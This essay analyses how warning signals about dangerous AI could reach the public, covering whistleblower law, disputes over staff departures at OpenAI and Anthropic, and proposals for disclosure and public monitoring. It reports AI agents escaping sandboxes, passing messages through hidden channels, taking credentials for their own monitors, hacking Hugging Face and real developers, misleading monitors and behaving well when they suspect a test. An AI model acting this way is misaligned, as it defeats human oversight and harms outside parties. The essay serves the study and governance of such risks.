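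Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, and the developer must update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. This could help information reach a company's leaders, although with only quarterly reports, OpenAI's leaders would have learned about the message board too late.

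Critics think lawmakers made the protection too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* compares the law with the vetoed SB 1047, which protected more kinds of information and defined employees more broadly, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The definition matters because people outside the safety team sometimes see a warning signal first. A programmer who finds that an agent has opened forbidden files may have no formal responsibility for critical safety incidents.

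The threshold of harm is also high, because "catastrophic risk" means the same here as in the rules on incident reports. An OpenAI employee who relied on that clause in June would have had to connect notes in a software store with a disaster on that scale. It might have been easier to argue that OpenAI was breaching SB 53 by not following its own published safety framework.

SB 53 does not protect employees for reporting to journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. However, an older California law protects employees who report a suspected breach of law to any government agency.

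### Washington and Brussels

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is not catastrophic. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court.

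The bill has been stalled in the Senate ever since. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

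Congress could also override the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Whether SB 53's employee protections would survive depends on the final wording.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office had already opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office send questions back to the person reporting. The directive is unusual in protecting some public statements, for example when an earlier report brought no proper response in time or when the public interest is in imminent danger. But because it protects reports of breaches, it may not cover someone who reports a danger that the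 AI Act does not prohibit. It is also of limited use to an engineer employed and dismissed in San Francisco.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they must reasonably believe | There is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | There is a substantial and specific danger, a security weakness or a breach of federal law | There is a breach of EU law, including the AI Act |
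| Whom they may tell | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, colleague who can investigate | Congress, the Justice Department, superior | Employer or authority |
| Public statements | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its contracts. Transformer finds the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Employees' reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company if those employees later sued. Most staff work "at will", so OpenAI can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissed staff could lose valuable future payouts.

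Anthropic published its policy about a year later, and no scandal prompted it. In its 2024 safety framework, it had already promised that staff could anonymously report breaches to the officer responsible for the framework. Complaints about that officer would go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. As written, these promises are more specific than OpenAI's and avoid some of the conflict of interest, but Anthropic can rewrite its own framework.

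Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal reporting channels and what happens to the reports. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a trusted channel from one that nobody dares to use. OpenAI had not agreed to publish this information when Anthropic was preparing its policy. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had answered his campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not respond to Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

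### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he left two months before his equity was due to vest. He said the money had hardly affected his decision.

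The passages in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) contain no new measurement, incident or internal document. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed break-ins by their models in July. Coxon added testimony that his colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people softened this in public. According to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic*, he later told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic had an internal Slack channel where staff discussed the models' growing abilities, and that many colleagues spoke of an "endgame". These accounts of a workplace might help an outsider judge the companies' public statements, but not what any model can do.

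Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making models behave as people intend), replied that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. The lack of a plan is closer to a fact about the company than his risk estimate, which is an opinion, and he was well placed to know about it.

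The resignation drew attention from lawmakers and people outside the field. On September 12, days after Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, describes the move as a response to safety concerns generally. The Hugging Face break-in had raised many of those concerns, so it is hard to say how much Coxon contributed.

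### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up.

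The researchers believe OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were pretexts. Korbak wrote that the company told him in person, without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes Korbak's own explanation, that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

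Wang, by contrast, said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. In their joint letter, the three researchers add that she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also write that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

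OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

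Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism before. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September 11 post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. This suggests that he wasn't fired for public criticism alone. But the company dismissed three of its best-known internal critics at once and, by Korbak's account, put nothing in writing. Both sides could also be partly right, if the researchers broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

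The public learned little about any model from the affair. The researchers denied leaking information for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's new, less monitorable model designs. That article seems to have contained a more important warning signal than anything in the dispute over the dismissals. The public did learn that on October 9, almost four weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. The researchers also had to ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess" where the lines are, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* in the newsletter thezvi.

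OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models' reasoning readable and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked what the company was hiding and promised to send it a "demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. METR declined to comment.

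SB 53 would probably not help the researchers much if they sued over their talks with METR, because METR is not on the list of protected recipients. Korbak's internal warnings are a better basis for a claim, if he could show that they concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to his dismissal. This uncertainty may discourage other employees from speaking. An outside evaluator needs staff to explain unfamiliar records and point out what is missing, and staff who fear for their jobs will volunteer less.

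### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He published his reasons in The Atlantic under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Most of the essay is argument. Robinson thought the company was rushing from launch to launch and relying on fixing problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection against human error. But he also made one factual claim, that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of preventing financial collapses. Outsiders could partly check this by searching job titles, although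 he could have missed people in a large company.

Robinson's account carries weight because he wrote the documents in which OpenAI described its models' risks to the public. His views were also less extreme than Coxon's, so readers who dismiss talk of extinction may take him more seriously. thezvi quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam calling the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, and pausing training or holding models back when necessary. The commitment to work with more outside evaluators predated the essay, so Robinson may have changed little at the company.

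### More than two dozen unnamed sources

The Axios report of November 24 on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI came closer than the resignations to revealing warning signals. Some sources described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Some of the most advanced systems hid how they reached an answer or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

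If correct, these are new facts about models, and they matter because a developer has few sources of warning. One is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, which is much less useful if the reasoning is false. But outsiders cannot use these facts, because the published accounts do not say which model misled its monitors, how often, or in what test. A volcanologist with equivalent information would know that some volcano was restless but not which one. With this many sources, invention is unlikely, but readers cannot tell whether the sources saw the tests themselves or heard about them from colleagues.

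The report also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah reports that some feared executives would put profit before safety. These are opinions, but the disagreement is useful to know about.

Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. No published account describes either company releasing the test results behind the claims.

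Congress may soon be able to get warning signals from AI company employees. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their promises to investigate AI companies. A subpoena would let staff testify under their own names without having to volunteer, and a private confidentiality agreement is generally not a valid reason to refuse.

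### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to restrict what staff may say. Staff disclosures carry the same security risks as published incident reports, and a researcher can reveal years of expensive work to a rival in a few sentences. AI developers also have to guard against spies and dishonest employees, which they cannot do if anyone may open a colleague's inbox or hand over files whenever they think it is right. Executives also worry that staff would use a broad right to disclose as an excuse to release trade secrets.

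Confidentiality can help outside evaluators. OpenAI let METR's investigators see transcripts on agreed terms. If staff had secretly shared more, the company would have had reason to refuse the next investigation.

These arguments support rules about how staff disclose information and to whom. They do not justify vague rules, dismissals without written reasons, or treating warnings and leaked designs as equally serious breaches. An employee can report that a model deceived its monitors in a particular test without revealing how the company trained it.

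### How much this channel can carry

Staff disclosures have one great advantage over other ways of getting information from an AI company, because the company cannot simply decline to take part. When a company reports selectively, staff may be the only people who can say what it left out, as Reuters' unnamed sources did in the case of the German wiki.

The public statements of 2026 came late. No employee publicly warned Hugging Face before the July break-in. Coxon resigned about two months after it, and Robinson resigned a month after him. Employees seem to speak out when they have lost confidence in their employer, which may take years, but a useful warning about the software store had to come within days.

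What employees stand to lose also affects who speaks. An employee with savings and good prospects can give up unvested shares more easily than a junior colleague whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Even those who speak may leave out the most useful details, because sharing a test result carries more legal risk than giving a general opinion. That could explain why the named critics said so much about culture and the race between companies, while the claims about particular behaviour came from people who stayed anonymous.

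Readers then have to judge the speaker as well as the evidence, asking whether Wang opened the email by accident, whether Coxon is an alarmist, or whether a dismissed employee has a grudge. Sayidali and colleagues give another example from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product. The company said the two events were unrelated, and she denied its allegation of misconduct. The public learned hardly anything about the product's risks from the dispute.

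Scientists at the Alaska Volcano Observatory publish warning signals as part of their job. They could release the notices about Mount Spurr without resigning, and readers who distrusted them could look at the monitoring data. When the unrest ended, they announced that in a routine notice too. An AI employee who has resigned over a danger has no such easy way to report that the danger has passed, and may no longer be able to tell whether it has.

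## Objections to the comparison, and proposals for public monitoring

Scientists at a US volcano observatory warn people because the law gives their agency that job. No public body has the same job for AI. The argument for creating one has four premises:

1. Signs of serious AI harm appear early enough for someone to act on them.
2. The companies that hold those signs have reasons to delay or withhold them.
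3. A public body with a duty to warn would release them sooner.
4. Earlier release would reduce the harm.

AI differs from a volcano in ways that could weaken any of these, so each needs its own evidence.

### Do early signs of serious harm exist?

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes for two months before they broke into Hugging Face, so warning signs do precede some AI harm. But that break-in injured nobody, and the harms that worry people most are much larger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents with the wrong aims could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so nobody can check which signs come before one.

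Volcanologists have watched many eruptions and can sometimes put rough odds on the next one. AI researchers have no agreed scale that links a signal to a probability of harm. If a model deceives its monitor in one test out of a hundred, they cannot say whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million.

This is a weakness, but US volcano alert levels are not probabilities either. Scientists use their judgement to choose the level that describes what a volcano is doing. An AI scale could also describe what has already happened: agents have broken a rule inside their sandbox, escaped the sandbox, or attacked somebody else's computers. Readers would know how serious the incidents had been, but not how likely worse ones were. To estimate that, researchers would also need a record of the warning signals that weren't followed by anything worse, which AI companies rarely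 publish.

### Models that recognise a test

Magma behaves the same whether or not a seismometer is nearby, but an AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's tests as tests and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test it covers, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may still reject it, and the figure does not show how often the suspicion changed the model's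 behaviour. But if a model suspects a test nearly every time it is tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence, though a developer might dismiss it by arguing that the model thought its victims were simulated. The British institute had reason to examine this excuse because Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the institute's hacking tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

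The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means a designed test that finds warning signs deserves more trust than one that finds none.

Some warning signals do not come from designed tests. OpenAI's alert on June 27, for example, came from a security tool that monitors network traffic. Such tools are the closest thing AI has to a seismometer, although a capable model might learn to avoid them too. An eruption can bury a seismometer, but an AI agent may also be able to gain access to the tools that monitor it. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool.

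### Reasons to withhold

The premise about companies' motives is the easiest to support, because Amodei has conceded part of it. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

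Companies reply that AI data can help rivals and attackers in a way that earthquake records cannot. How much it helps depends on the data. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes how a model behaves from safeguards that catch it misbehaving. Describing the training will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing the safeguards might. Disclosing which model family an internal model belongs to could also reveal a new training run to rivals, so the researchers suggest giving that information to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

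These reasons justify holding back details or waiting a little, but not hiding the fact that agents at some company got out of their sandbox, because an attacker would learn very little from that alone.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a company that must publish what it finds about its own practices may prefer not to investigate them closely. A badly designed disclosure rule could therefore leave everyone, including the company, with fewer signals than before.

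### Would a public body publish sooner?

In the summer of 2026 a public body and a private company had similar accidents within weeks of each other. The British institute ran 122 hacking tests on seven models between July 25 and 28, with the models' usual filters switched off, as OpenAI's had been. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute later found 19 unauthorized actions in ten of the tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people on GitHub and used them to press a real developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

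Security monitoring detected a test machine connecting through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute ended the running tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour. It published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of June 27 and disclosed the alert to the public two months later.

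The comparison favours the institute, but by less than those dates suggest. Its staff had read OpenAI's announcement four days before their own tests began, so they knew what an odd network connection might mean. The institute also had no product to protect, and much of the embarrassment fell on Anthropic, whose model was involved. Obsolete asks why, after that announcement, the institute was still testing hacking models with internet access and without better live monitoring. The institute was no more careful than the company beforehand, but it stopped and published much sooner.

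The American centre for testing AI, by contrast, stopped publishing its assessments when the administration told it to. A public body needs a duty to issue warnings, and that duty must be hard for the government to suspend. It also helps if outsiders can see some of the same data, as they can at Mount Rainier, because they would then notice if officials kept quiet. Without these conditions, a government office could receive a warning signal that a company had kept from the public, and withhold it too.

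### Who could act on a warning

One objection to the comparison is that a developer can stop its model, whereas nobody can stop a volcano and scientists can only help people get out of its way. On this view, it may be enough for the developer to know about the warning signals, and it usually knows first.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against this. The people who could stop the tests also wanted the results, and Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

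Even a developer that stops its own model at once may leave others exposed to the same problem. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, accidentally gave some of Anthropic's models access to the internet, and they began hacking real organizations. Obsolete reports that the firm made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, and the result was similar. If either company had noticed the problem promptly and disclosed it, the other could have checked its own arrangements with Irregular.

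The objection that the public cannot evacuate is stronger. Many people in Armero could have walked to higher ground, but someone who reads that an unreleased model has deceived its monitors can do nothing immediate about it. However, volcano observatories also write for specialists such as pilots, who can change course. The equivalent readers for AI would be companies that host code or data, software suppliers, operators of important computer systems and other AI developers. They can cancel exposed passwords, fix flaws and search their own records.

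Warning hosting companies works only if the danger is an attack from outside. If a developer's internal model were quietly sabotaging the training of its successor, a hosting company could do nothing. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, could step in. The public could press them to act, but that takes weeks or months. Releasing warning signals earlier would therefore reduce some harms much more than others, and calling the likely victims directly would often do more good than a public notice.

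### What developers could disclose

Proposals for reform mostly address one or two of the four premises. Charnock and colleagues mainly want to limit companies' freedom to withhold. Their paper lists questions about internal models under four headings: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has, and how it governs their use. Because answering all of them would be a burden, the researchers would start with four:

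- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The researchers prefer a regular report to a chapter in the document released with a new product, because some internal models never become products.

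A truthful answer to the question about safeguards could have been useful in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on its hacking tests, and an outside reader might have asked why. To answer the question about planned responses, OpenAI would also have had to decide in advance what staff should do when agents started to communicate without permission.

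Outsiders cannot verify the answers without seeing the models. Charnock and colleagues admit this weakness, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, however, argues that a developer could easily game a required risk report, and that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A company could also give accurate answers that are too general to be useful. The questions would still help, mainly by establishing what is normal at each company, but somebody has to check the answers.

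### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that also called for slower progress in AI, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. These "embedded evaluators" would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

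In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

Anthropic has tested part of the plan on itself. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological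 risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms are much better than six days at OpenAI with a fixed list of questions, but six people may not be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell would still rather have the six than not have them, but he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

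Unlike an observatory, the evaluators were also chosen by Anthropic, and although they may publish what they find, in October 2026 no law obliged them to warn anyone. A law could change both. Kwon and Casper note that US government inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities and see the monitoring data in real time. Of these proposals, an AI inspectorate on that model would do most to support the premise that a public body would release signals sooner, but it would also be the most expensive.

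The proposed limit on speed addresses a different problem, which is that a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model may help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own rule is 14 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Volcanologists at Pinatubo had ten weeks because the magma happened to rise slowly. Lawmakers could decide how much time AI evaluators get, but a waiting period wouldn't stop a model from attacking something during testing.

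### Wider incident definitions

Existing laws mostly require a report after serious harm, so the simplest reform is to widen the definition of an incident. A legislature could require a report whenever AI agents get out of a sandbox, take over a system without permission or communicate through a forbidden channel, even if they do no damage. Companies would then have less discretion to keep such events private. A useful alert scale also needs a record of which signals led to harm and which did not, and these reports would build one over time.

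The difficulty is volume, since agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on OpenAI's second message board alone. A law that treated each of these as an incident would overwhelm the office receiving the reports, while a law that treated the whole episode as one incident would have to define where an episode begins. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, identifies the sorting of incident information as one of the choices California has to make early. It also describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon and leave people unprotected if they wait for better evidence. Broader reporting is a fairly low-risk response to this dilemma, because it produces evidence without forbidding anything, and the state could drop any category of report that turned out to be useless.

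### Publishing without being told to

Companies sometimes release revealing data voluntarily. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, according to Charnock and colleagues. It also published detailed test results before releasing the model and disclosed a large jump in the model's hacking ability.

Outsiders can use a company's productivity figures to judge how much AI is speeding up AI development. But these figures are summaries, and outsiders cannot recalculate them the way a seismologist could recalculate figures from the Rainier catalogue.

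These disclosures weaken the claim that companies will always hide commercially sensitive data. But a steep improvement is also good advertising, so the disclosures don't show that companies will publish data that embarrasses them. Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish, and a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers look bad. A gain in productivity also doesn't show what a model will do, just as a volcano's swelling doesn't show how large an eruption will be. Still, such figures would be one of the better public tools for monitoring AI if every large developer published them regularly.

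### The opposition

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, similarly argues that rules made for companies that can afford large legal teams would let the leading companies write those rules and keep others out. He also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, saying that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who would oversee it.

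The charge should be taken seriously, because Anthropic is one of the leading companies and a slower race may suit whoever is ahead. Anthropic also helped invent the evaluator system that the law would require of its rivals. But Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

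The objection also applies more to an agency that can delay a model than to an observatory that only collects data and publishes warnings. Companies will fight to control the power to delay models. They have much less to gain from controlling an observatory, although a developer might still try to get a rival's problems published before its own.

Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold the country back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China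 for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, so governments may still agree to warn each other even if they will not agree to slow down.

### June 27 with a live feed

Suppose that in June 2026 a public body had received the security alerts from OpenAI's research network as they happened, along with the responders' notes, and had a legal duty to warn anyone in danger. Readers can work out from OpenAI's technical report roughly what that body could have known on June 27, when a security tool detected the network scan.

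| Fact | Could the body have known it on June 27? |
|---|---|
| Something was scanning the network | Yes, from the alert |
| Agents in a hacking test were using the software store as a message board and as a way through the network | Yes, once the responders had worked it out |
| Another team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access in May | Only if the feed included that team's observations |
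| Agents had taken control of the store the day before | Perhaps, if someone had looked for new administrator accounts |
| Agents would get out on July 8 | No, because they used a different flaw that nobody had yet discovered |
| Agents would break into Hugging Face | No, though they had used its site without permission in May |

The body could not have forecast the break-in, but it could have issued something like a volcano "advisory". It could have warned that AI agents at a developer were communicating without permission and looking for ways through its network, and advised hosting companies to check for exposed credentials. Hugging Face would have had two weeks to check. It might have found the working credentials in a public dataset on its own site before an agent did on July 10, which would have closed one route. But the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, and the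 agents in the British tests created new accounts when they needed them, so the warning might only have slowed the attack.

The body could also have asked OpenAI to stop the test, but a short pause would probably not have been enough. OpenAI shut the store down on July 5, and within three days the agents had a new way out and a new message board, hidden in folder names. The research model had already learned these habits in training. To prevent the break-in, someone had to connect the alert in June with the notes in May and conclude that the model itself was the problem. Outside analysts with both sets of records and no deadline might have managed it. But they might also have been watching five other companies that week, each with its own hacking tests and harmless scans, and with no record of how often such scans led to anything.

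June 27 was a Saturday, so the body would also have needed a watch office staffed around the clock, like the one Congress told USGS to set up for volcanoes.
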